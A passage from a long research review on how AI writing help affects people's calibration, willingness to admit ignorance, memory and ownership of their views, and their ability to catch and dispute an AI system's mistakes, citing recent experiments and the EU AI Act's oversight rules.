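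*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) offers a starting point for such a trial. It compared students who planned and worded a reflective text with help from AI with students who answered the same reflection questions in plain text boxes, and later asked both groups to reflect on another situation. This design separates the effect of the AI from that of the questions, unlike a comparison between using AI and writing alone. A well-written reflection can still be wrong about its writer, so researchers would also need to check its accuracy.

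A long trial should also pay some participants for good work in the final test. If the gap between the groups disappears among those paid, people had mainly stopped trying. If it remains but closes after a few weeks of writing unaided, they were out of practice. Comparing each person's results with those from before the trial would show whether she had got worse or had only failed to improve.

A comparison group will be hard to find because so many people already use AI. One student in the pilot by Song and colleagues who was used to writing with AI struggled badly when assigned to write without it. For someone like that, the condition without AI is a sudden withdrawal rather than a normal way of working.

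## Recognising when one does not know enough to judge

Someone who struggles to write an email without AI may be out of practice, or she may not have worked out what she thinks. In the second case, the difficulty is useful. When Marta typed "My main worry is" and stopped, she did not know how the sentence should end. If she had noticed this, she could have looked for the reason or told her colleague that she needed another day.

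Inline suggestions tend to appear when a writer pauses, as they did in the experiment by Bhat and colleagues. She may be looking for a word or may not have a view yet, but in both cases a finished sentence fills the gap that would have reminded her something was missing. A full draft can hide the gaps in a whole argument, much as people believe they understand how a lock works until they have to explain it.

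Difficulty putting a thought into words is only a rough sign of not knowing enough, since people also get stuck when they are tired or writing in a second language. Ease is no better as a sign of understanding, since the students in the jam experiment easily found reasons that misled them.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence in a set of judgments is right about 70% of the time (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). Suppose Marta makes ten claims about the museum's budget and is 70% sure of each. She is well calibrated if seven are true, but overconfident by 30 percentage points if only four are.

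Even if her ratings were well calibrated, she could not use them to pick out the wrong claims, because she rated all ten the same. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately, by checking whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

People need both abilities to know when to suspend judgment, that is, when to decline to answer because they do not know enough. How sure they should be before answering depends on how bad a mistake would be. If they would lose as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one, answering is worthwhile only when they are more than 50% sure.

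### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the AI model nearly always answered wrongly.

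In the first experiment, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI did so on 6%. The AI had failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

Wrong answers were not penalised in these two experiments, so some people may have copied the AI's answer without believing it. In the next experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so on average they were well calibrated. People who could ask the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right. Some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without the AI. If it had only supplied answers where people had none, they would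 have got as many right as the people without it.

In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
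| AI on request, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still answered "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. In the first of these experiments, the average results imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over six questions, when answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. People without AI also guessed too often. Only about 42% of the answers they gave were right, which implies a loss of about 8 cents.

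In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and people suspended judgment about as rarely as when they had to request it. Writing assistants and search engines often show text this way, so Marta could fail to notice that she doesn't know enough to judge, even without choosing to consult a model.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity", because participants behaved more cautiously when money was at stake. That is plausible, but the money restored only a small part of their caution, and nobody retested the participants without the AI. The experiments also can't establish why people stopped saying "I don't know". They may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer that was already there, or mistaken a fluent reply for knowledge. Only the last explanation fits the idea that fluent text removes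 a useful signal.

In the experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. Those who had worked with AI alone underestimated their score by about 0.5 questions on average, and those who had worked without AI by about 0.9. Across all the conditions, there were no significant differences in these errors or in how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is some evidence that people can be badly calibrated about answers they take from an AI without becoming worse at judging their own.

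### Good and bad advice on reasoning problems

The film experiments can't show what happens when the AI is sometimes right. Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI was right in three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

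In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers set it to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

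Average confidence was 65.3% among people working alone and 77.0% among those using the chatbot. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so its users solved roughly 51% of the problems overall. People were overconfident by about 20 points without it and 26 points with it. This change was much smaller than in the film experiment because good advice here raised people's scores as well as their confidence.

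The third experiment is more worrying because participants, who rated their confidence in each answer, were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. The odds of a correct answer did rise by 22% for every 10-point increase in confidence, but these ratings were little help in spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

Shaw and Nave also paid some of these participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. If the improvement came mostly from the feedback, the result gives little reason to expect the same of Marta, because nobody tells her after each sentence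 whether it was what she meant.

Shaw and Nave required participants in all three experiments to answer, and did not measure how often they would have preferred to say "I don't know". The results concern whether people notice bad advice, which is related to suspending judgment but not the same.

### Confidence and checking at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly confidence in AI is associated with less critical thinking at work. Survey participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one, for example by checking a fact or adjusting the tone of an email. They reported doing so in about 60% of the tasks.

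People with one more point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, had roughly half the odds of thinking critically about a task. For example, if 60% of people at one level of confidence thought critically, about 43% would at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds of thinking critically.

Some participants had thought about what they wanted to say before they asked for help, or rewrote the output until it sounded like them. Others thought wording was too simple to need attention. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional and explained that "critical thinking didn't feel relevant". Some accepted the output because they doubted they could do a task such as writing a legal letter themselves. Someone in that position may be aware of what she doesn't know and still be unable to tell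 whether the AI is right.

The study has the usual limits of a survey, and some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. The researchers also did not check whether participants' confidence in AI was justified. People may trust AI most on tasks it does well, where there is less to correct.

In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), the share of ChatGPT users who believed their answer was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by 9.5, 12.8 and 21.5 percentage points on three problems. But the share of correct answers covers everyone who attempted each problem, including people who had not used ChatGPT, so the gaps don't directly measure how accurately the users judged their own answers.

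### When it makes sense to trust the AI

Relying on a source that is usually right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Whether the participants were right to trust the AI depends on what they could reasonably expect beforehand. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing this. When the researchers put the same six questions to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models often answered correctly, though all failed the hardest question. Someone used to chatbots that are right three times out of four might reasonably be about 75% confident in an answer from one.

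These experiments show that people who rely on an AI have little protection when it is wrong, because their confidence stays high. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. The experiments don't show that people are foolish to trust AI. Under time pressure in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot solved 71% of the problems when it was right, while people who rarely or never used it solved 34%. The users would have solved far fewer of these problems if they had never trusted the chatbot.

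The film questions, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, are also trivial, and 10 cents gives people little reason to care about the answers. Microsoft Research, where most of Lee's co-authors work, takes the survey to suggest that people review AI output more thoroughly when more is at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect seen with the film questions to occur in any subject where an AI readily offers a confident answer, but they have not tested this. Participants who gave up their own correct answers may have held them only weakly, and people might more stubbornly defend a view that matters to them.

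A bigger limitation is that the AI supplied facts and solutions, not wording for people's own thoughts, so the percentages do not directly apply to Marta's email. She knows she has never seen the film, but she may not realise that her objection is unfinished. Even without AI, she might have said "I don't know yet" less often than the film participants, so AI would have less room to reduce how often she says it.

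### Testing it on people's own views

Researchers could study the effect of articulation itself by asking people about proposals on which many are undecided, such as closing a road in their town. They would randomly assign some people to write their view alone, others to answer an AI's questions, and others to give an AI one line and receive a full statement. A fourth group would read the AI's full statements as someone else's opinion, which would separate the effect of learning new arguments from that of seeing them presented as one's own. Everyone could then choose "I haven't made up my mind" without penalty.

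If fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge after getting an AI draft, the draft might have helped them decide. To test for overconfidence, researchers could ask people how likely they were to hold the same view a month later, after reading the best arguments on both sides, and then check whether they did. If people in every group said 90%, but 85% of those who wrote alone kept their view and only 60% of those with a draft did, the drafts would have made people overconfident about their own opinions. Researchers could also ask how the proposal would work, to test whether people overestimated their knowledge of the facts.

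No published experiment seems to have done this, though several have done parts of it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* used people's real political views. Its AI paragraphs made writers sound more confident to readers, but it did not test whether the writers became more certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) started from people's own ideas. Its 557 participants tried to discover a rule, and the researchers varied whether the feedback tended to confirm or disconfirm their guesses. However, the rule had a correct answer, and the AI responded to the guesses rather than wording them.

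Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) ran the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a dinner party, by listing the steps they would take. For the second and third events, a random half saw a list of steps from ChatGPT beside the box they typed in. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each list.

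People who saw the list wrote plans that covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for those who did not. But they included only 17.9% of the steps missing from the list, while people without it thought of 24.7%. Because the list looked complete, they were apparently less likely to ask what else the event needed. Marta could likewise overlook the school groups if a sensible draft leaves them out.

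The effect on confidence is less clear. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice made people more confident, but after planning, average self-confidence did not differ between those who had seen the list and those who had not. Among those who had seen it, confidence after planning depended less on confidence beforehand, so any gain was probably limited to people who started out unsure. The list did not measurably worsen calibration, since more confident people wrote fuller plans in both groups. When everyone planned the fourth event without help, those who had seen the earlier lists were no more confident than the others.

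## Which kinds of AI help leave the thinking to the writer

The people who planned a dinner party with ChatGPT's list in front of them missed steps that weren't on it. If ChatGPT had given them questions instead, such as who was coming and what could go wrong, they would have had to make the list themselves. Researchers have begun to compare these kinds of help, mostly by changing an ordinary chatbot so that the writer has more to do.

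### Six chatbots that are harder to use

For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people each write eight texts of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Participants wrote one text alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with versions the researchers had deliberately made harder to use. After each text, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt it was their own. Later in the session, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they wrote down what they remembered of all eight texts. The researchers scored this recall from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

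| How people wrote | Sense of ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.71 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot only asks questions | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| Request needs at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long at most | 3.92 | Better than with the ordinary chatbot |
| Chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 3.38 | Better than with the ordinary chatbot |
| Reply disappears after 15 seconds | 3.21 | Better than with the ordinary chatbot |
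| Writer drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 | No significant difference |
| Reply shows only while the writer holds down four keys | 3.00 | Better than with the ordinary chatbot |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 | 0.38 |

People whose chatbot only asked questions remembered almost as much as when they wrote alone. This fits the generation effect, because they still had to find and word every point. Participants also had to pick their own sentence out of four, one of which was a paraphrase. With the ordinary chatbot, 63% chose correctly, compared with nearly everyone with the chatbots that asked questions or replied one sentence at a time.

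The gap between 0.88 and 0.38 probably overstates what people lose by using a chatbot. Each participant wrote in all eight ways, and the generation effect tends to look larger when the same people both produce and read material. The study also measured memory and feelings of ownership, not how well participants thought about nuclear power.

Making people draft first did less for memory than one might expect. The chatbot commented on the draft and then added ideas in prose that the writer could adopt. One participant explained what they knew about space exploration, then asked the chatbot to summarise it in 50 to 75 words, so the ideas were largely the participant's but the final wording was the chatbot's. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it suggests that a first attempt may not be enough if the model then writes the final version. When asked afterwards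 which altered version of the chatbot had given them the greatest sense of ownership, participants named this one second most often.

All six versions raised people's workload and took longer on average than writing without AI. People took about 3 minutes per text with the ordinary chatbot and about 6 with the one that asked questions. So someone who can write a short text alone saves no time with such a tool, and has reason to use it only if it improves her thinking.

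Questions were also unhelpful to people who already knew what they wanted to say. One participant had settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Marta doesn't yet know what she wants to say when she stops after "My main worry is", so a question might help her more than a finished sentence.

### Trying alone before asking

*Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) tested whether people benefit from having their own ideas before they consult a chatbot. In the study, 196 university students thought of ways to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest came up with their own ideas first and then used ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, all three groups invented a product without AI.

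The students who used ChatGPT freely came up with the most creative solutions to the first task. On the second task, they did about as well as those who had worked alone throughout, so one session of free use did not measurably reduce their creativity. But the students who had thought first did better than the other two groups.

The order may not have made the difference, because the students who thought first also had guidance on how to use ChatGPT, while those without guidance mostly told it to produce solutions. A group that got the same guidance but consulted ChatGPT from the start would have separated the effect of order from the effect of guidance. Inventing a product also differs from working out an objection, since an invention doesn't have to match anything the inventor already feels.

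Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the timing of AI access more precisely. Their 393 participants played city council members. A company had contaminated the water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. Different groups could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors such as made-up facts.

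Whether it was better to start with the chatbot or alone clearly depended on how much time people had. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays, though this difference was only a trend. The extra 20 minutes improved the essays of people who started alone a lot, but those of people who started with the chatbot only a little.

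Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Those who got it only at the end made about as many arguments as people without it, but balanced the two sides better. Using AI late in this way is promising for independent judgment, because these people had already worked through the documents and could use the chatbot to find what they had missed. Marta could write her objection first and then ask the AI for the best case in favour of the closures.

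Participants barely noticed these differences and rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so people may not be able to tell from experience which order suits them.

### Making the writer plan the draft

Writers can also do the planning and leave the sentences to the model. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two briefs with AI, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work. For the first brief, about half the participants had to fill in two panels before the AI wrote a draft. In one panel, they stated what message they wanted to convey, to whom and with what result. The other listed possible ways to divide up the task and points to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief with an ordinary chatbot.

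The researchers call these panels a metacognitive scaffold, or support for thinking about one's own thinking. The AI still supplied the text, so this isn't scaffolding in the sense used so far. It resembles the help Marta gets when she types bullet points, except that with the panels she would also have to decide what she wants her colleague to do.

People who used the panels wrote slightly better first briefs (effect size 0.29), but spent about 28 minutes on them, compared with 16 for the others. On the second brief they took no longer than the others and still did slightly better (0.21). They also gave the AI clearer instructions, scoring 14.4 out of 39 for stating their goals and breaking down the task, compared with 11.1. A language model graded all the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of a sample. The human raters also preferred the briefs by people who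 had used the panels.

This shows that people can learn to direct an AI better, at least for the next half hour. Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the study didn't test whether they could write or think better alone.

The evidence on memory is weaker. Three days later, the researchers asked participants what topics they had written about, and only 159 people, about half, answered. Among them, 65% of those who had used the panels remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used only the ordinary chatbot. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. The dropout rate was about the same in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be small or very large. The question was also very easy, since people got credit for naming either topic, even in the wrong order, and didn't have to remember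 an argument. Even so, over half of the chatbot-only group failed to name their first topic, which is surprising, though some may not have tried very hard.

### Tools that question the writer

Some developers have built tools that examine a writer's reasoning without correcting it. With *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026), a person first writes an argumentative essay without feedback. A language model then identifies the claims and the reasons for them, and checks whether each reason supports its claim. When it finds a gap, a chatbot asks about that step, for example how a fall in visitors on Mondays supports closing on Tuesdays as well. The chatbot is instructed not to give the answer. The tool waits until the writer has put the problem into words, then adds a note to the essay as a reminder to fix it.

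The design draws on research into self-explanation. Hugenroth and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and others, in which people were better at judging arguments when an AI phrased its explanations as questions.

Their own evaluation mostly measured the software. On 100 essays that people had already annotated, the model found 91% of the links between claims and reasons. On 100 pairs of sentences, it was right 87% of the time about whether one followed from the other. Errors at that rate could send a writer looking for gaps that don't exist. Only seven people tried the tool, four of them with the chatbot, and the pilot did not test whether anyone reasoned better. One of the four chatbot users said that it "let me think for myself", while another complained that it asked about something the next sentences already answered.

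Many AI journaling tools also ask questions. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed 45 tools for tracking or reflecting on emotions, 13 of which supported journaling. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026) mentions two journaling tools, DiaryMate and JournalAIde, and notes that conversational tools may keep people from repeatedly going over the same painful thoughts. That could help Marta if she writes about last year's cuts and keeps returning to the same conversation.

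Evaluations of such tools have tended not to measure self-knowledge. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026) used a language model to rate journal entries on how specifically they described a behaviour, whether they contained a plan and how emotionally engaged the writer seemed. It also used phone data on behaviour such as sleep and walking. Phone data can show whether someone carried out a plan to sleep more, but not whether she was right about what had been keeping her awake. *Designing KRIYA* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people about an AI companion that discusses users' health data with them and accepts corrections. Participants responded well, but the scenarios were hypothetical, so they could not check interpretations against their own lives.

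### When the words are the obstacle

People who have trouble finding words have the best reason to let AI supply them. A museum guide who recently moved from Poland might know exactly what is wrong with the closures at her museum but be able to write only "it is bad for schools" in English. If she writes alone, her colleagues will read a weaker objection than the one she has, and she may drop a point because she can't phrase it. She could instead write her full argument in Polish and have a model translate it, and she would still have done all the thinking.

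*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a survey of 5,229 researchers, more than 90% of whom found AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. But models sometimes change a writer's meaning, even when correcting grammar, and second-language writers are less likely to notice. The guide could check for this by having the English version translated back into Polish before she sends it.

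Dictation lets writers choose their own words and leave the tidying up to AI. *Rambler in the Wild* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 writers, none of them native English speakers, who used a dictation tool for up to ten days. A language model removed their hesitations, completed broken sentences and smoothed the transitions. For diaries and other personal writing, people often said everything in one go, so they had found their ideas and most of their words before they had the model split the text into parts they could rearrange.

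For letters and presentations, participants more often dictated an outline and had the model expand it. One participant dictated five points for a letter to a boyfriend, and the model turned each sentence into about five. Their instructions included adding an example, and a made-up example in a personal letter goes beyond tidying up what the writer said. So the same tool can leave nearly all the thinking to the speaker or do much of it for her, depending on how much she says first.

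The argument for AI help is especially strong for people with dyslexia or aphasia. A person with dyslexia may have to concentrate so hard on spelling that she has little attention left for her argument, and correction or dictation can relieve her of that work. If someone with aphasia can still reason well, a model could turn her few words into several possible sentences and let her choose. Without it, others might have to choose for her. However, aphasia can also impair understanding, which would make it hard for her to check the choices. The experiments compared here did not measure how much such writers gain, so the argument rests on what is known about the conditions rather than on trials of the tools.

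People who struggle to name their feelings may also need only a few suggested words. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* describes a chatbot by Nguyen and colleagues that helps users distinguish between emotions more finely. The user still has to compare the words with what she feels. If AI wrote the whole diary entry, it would do this for her.

Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output shapes which claims an author makes or how the author supports them. Both are acceptable if the author can understand, justify and defend each resulting claim. The author doesn't have to be able to produce the text from scratch, so a writer with dyslexia can meet this standard. Mirończuk is writing about research papers, where the main question is whether a claim holds up. The standard works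 less well for protecting self-knowledge, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended opinions they had never held.

### Directing an AI as a way of thinking

Some students report that writing with AI makes them think more. The Jerusalem Post describes a course at Iowa State University in which 38 undergraduates learned to write with AI. In one exercise, they had a chatbot produce convincing falsehoods to learn that fluent text can be wrong. A journalism student found that ChatGPT's opening sentences for news stories broke the rules of the form. It was more useful when the student explained the rules to it and asked for comments on an opening the student had written.

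To correct the model, the student had to state standards that might otherwise have gone unspoken. Marta might similarly learn something by explaining why a draft is wrong ("no, I don't mind losing visitors, I mind losing these visitors"). But Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz studied what students wrote about their own thinking and did not test whether their writing or reasoning improved. The students were also taking a course that taught them to be critical, and people without such habits may benefit less. *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity* (Sun et al., 2025), a field experiment, found that AI raised employees' creativity mainly if they were already good at planning and monitoring their own thinking.

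### People prefer the easier tool

Writers may prefer a tool that does more of the work for them. People who used the planning panels wrote better briefs, but they rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Similarly, the gratitude writers felt better after getting suggested sentences than after getting questions.

People also find ways around obstacles. When Chen and Gero required participants to write requests of at least 20 words, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters. In the study by Kewenig and colleagues, 40% of participants pasted much of the assignment into the chatbot as their instructions for the second brief, even though the best briefs could earn a bonus. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), an experiment on writing about a short story, excluded 7 of 54 people for using outside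 tools against instructions.

Refusing to give answers can also discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, according to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The paper's own study tested ways to change what people asked for instead. Participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer. It also raised their odds of later solving problems without AI by about half, which would turn a success rate of 60% into 69%. Offering other participants 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the solution, had no detectable effect.

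The message may have worked because it described each person's own behaviour. General warnings about biased or exaggerating AI did little in the writing experiments. A similar message for writers might show Marta that she has accepted four of the model's reasons and added none of her own. Welzel and Vincent tried a display that showed writers how closely their text matched the AI's suggestions, which seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. But only four people tested it, and awareness may not change what writers do.

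Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between questions and direct help as they worked. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer learning modes that favour guiding questions. It makes sense for these modes to be optional, because people often just need an email written, but they help only those who turn them on, and people in a hurry are the least likely to do so.

### Order, amount and type of help

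The best-supported advice is to start without AI when there is time. Two experiments with nearly 600 people in total support this, though the creativity experiment also gave people guidance and the water dispute experiment found only a trend in essay quality. Neither involved a view people already held. The advice may be wrong when time is short, since people who had only 10 minutes wrote better essays when they began with the chatbot.

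How much text a model should supply is less certain. Welzel and Vincent found that people's writing resembled the AI's suggestion more when they saw a complete answer than when they saw only key points and a structure. But the complete answers always came with an analytical task and the key points with a creative one, so the tasks may explain the difference. Chen and Gero's results for shorter replies also favour less text, although they come from 24 people doing very short assignments.

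Questions have the clearest advantage for memory and ownership, though the evidence again comes mostly from those 24 people, and nobody has shown that questions lead to better judgments or more accurate self-knowledge. They probably work best before a writer knows what she thinks. Once she knows, help with wording does less harm, and it may be the help she needs most if English is her second language or spelling exhausts her. Marta might spend ten minutes on a clumsy paragraph of her own, ask the model which parts are unclear, answer in her own words, and only then let it fix the sentences. She can let the model write routine emails, such as one about who will water the plants.

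## What this means for people's ability to oversee and disagree with AI

Letting AI phrase one's thoughts carries higher stakes when people have to judge the AI itself. A model can write an email about watering the plants without weakening anyone's judgment, but suppose Marta's museum is hiring, and an AI system reads the applications and proposes a shortlist for her to approve. Her job is to catch its mistakes, so she has to be able to disagree with it.

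### Four steps in disagreeing with an AI

Marta has to form her own view of an applicant, notice that the system's assessment differs, state her objection, and hold to it when the system produces a fluent defence of its choice.

The research on articulation is most relevant to how people form a view. In the co-writing experiments, people who read a suggestion considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. People who could consult a chatbot also rarely said that they didn't know enough to judge. If Marta reads the system's summary of an applicant before the application, she may only check whether the summary sounds reasonable.

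People can notice that their view differs from an AI system's only if they have formed one of their own. If they have come to remember the system's reason as theirs, they will find nothing to disagree with. Reviewers also miss many mistakes even when they are looking for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI more left more of its mistakes uncorrected.

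AI can help Marta state an objection, especially if she struggles to find the words. But writers tend to prefer AI versions that make them sound surer than they are, which could mislead whoever has to settle the dispute. Getting the wording from the system she is objecting to is also risky. She may feel that it undervalues people who have changed careers, but if she asks it to phrase this, it might write about "transferable skills". It already scores those, so her complaint would seem to have an answer.

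People often give up their position when an AI replies fluently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants apparently couldn't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one by talking to it.

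These participants had chosen an answer and rated their confidence before each conversation, so forming a view first did not protect them. However, the questions were so hard that people in a trial run got only 47% right when choosing between two answers, so participants had good reason to doubt themselves. They also had not written down the reasons for their answers. People who justify a belief tend to hold it more strongly, so writing out her reasons might help Marta stand by her objection, whether or not she was right.

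### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Marta catches the system's mistakes only when she doesn't make them too. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets wrong and *b* the share Marta gets wrong when she judges for herself. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in *ab* of cases. If their mistakes tend to fall on the same cases, the probability is higher:

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1−*a*)*b*(1−*b*))

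Here *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. The formula comes from scoring each mistake as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The standard deviation is then √(*a*(1−*a*)) for the system's scores and √(*b*(1−*b*)) for Marta's. The correlation is the overlap between their mistakes beyond what chance would produce, divided by the product of these standard deviations, so multiplying *r* by that product gives the extra overlap.

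Suppose the system errs in 5% of cases and Marta in 20%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. Out of 1,000 applications, the system gets 50 wrong:

| Correlation | System's mistakes Marta catches | System's mistakes she misses | Share missed | Correct decisions she objects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 190 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 19 | 37% | 181 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 27 | 55% | 173 |
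| 0.4 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 155 |

Marta is right in 80% of cases in every row, so nobody could detect the loss from her accuracy alone. Even with no correlation, most of her objections are wrong, because the system makes far fewer mistakes than she does. Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to review the case, but not to overrule the system automatically.

Deference can have the same effect while lowering her error rate. Suppose she accepts the system's decision without thinking in 44% of cases and judges the rest independently. She again misses about 55% of the system's mistakes, but her error rate falls from 20% to about 13% because the system is usually right. Her manager might conclude that the system had made her a better reviewer.

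People and AI make some of the same mistakes even when they work separately. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions to GPT-5-mini and to people without special expertise. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions. If that figure covers the same set of questions, the majority was also wrong on about 71% of the questions the model got wrong, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.29. The people had not seen the model's answers, so the overlap presumably arose because some questions are hard for everyone.

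The overlap between person and AI can grow once one sees the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

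Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's, and that hospitals measure how often the doctor and the model are both wrong on the same case. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document review tool that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's and highlights the differences.

This safeguard assumes that the first judgment is the person's own. If Marta uses a chatbot to word her notes on each applicant, and the shortlisting system runs on the same model, the two assessments may share mistakes even though she wrote hers first. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much using AI to word a judgment raises the correlation between the person's mistakes and the system's. Measuring this would be useful because the table suggests that even a small rise matters.

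### What European law requires of overseers

If Marta's museum is in the European Union, its shortlisting system would normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because it filters job applications. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let an overseer understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. It must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

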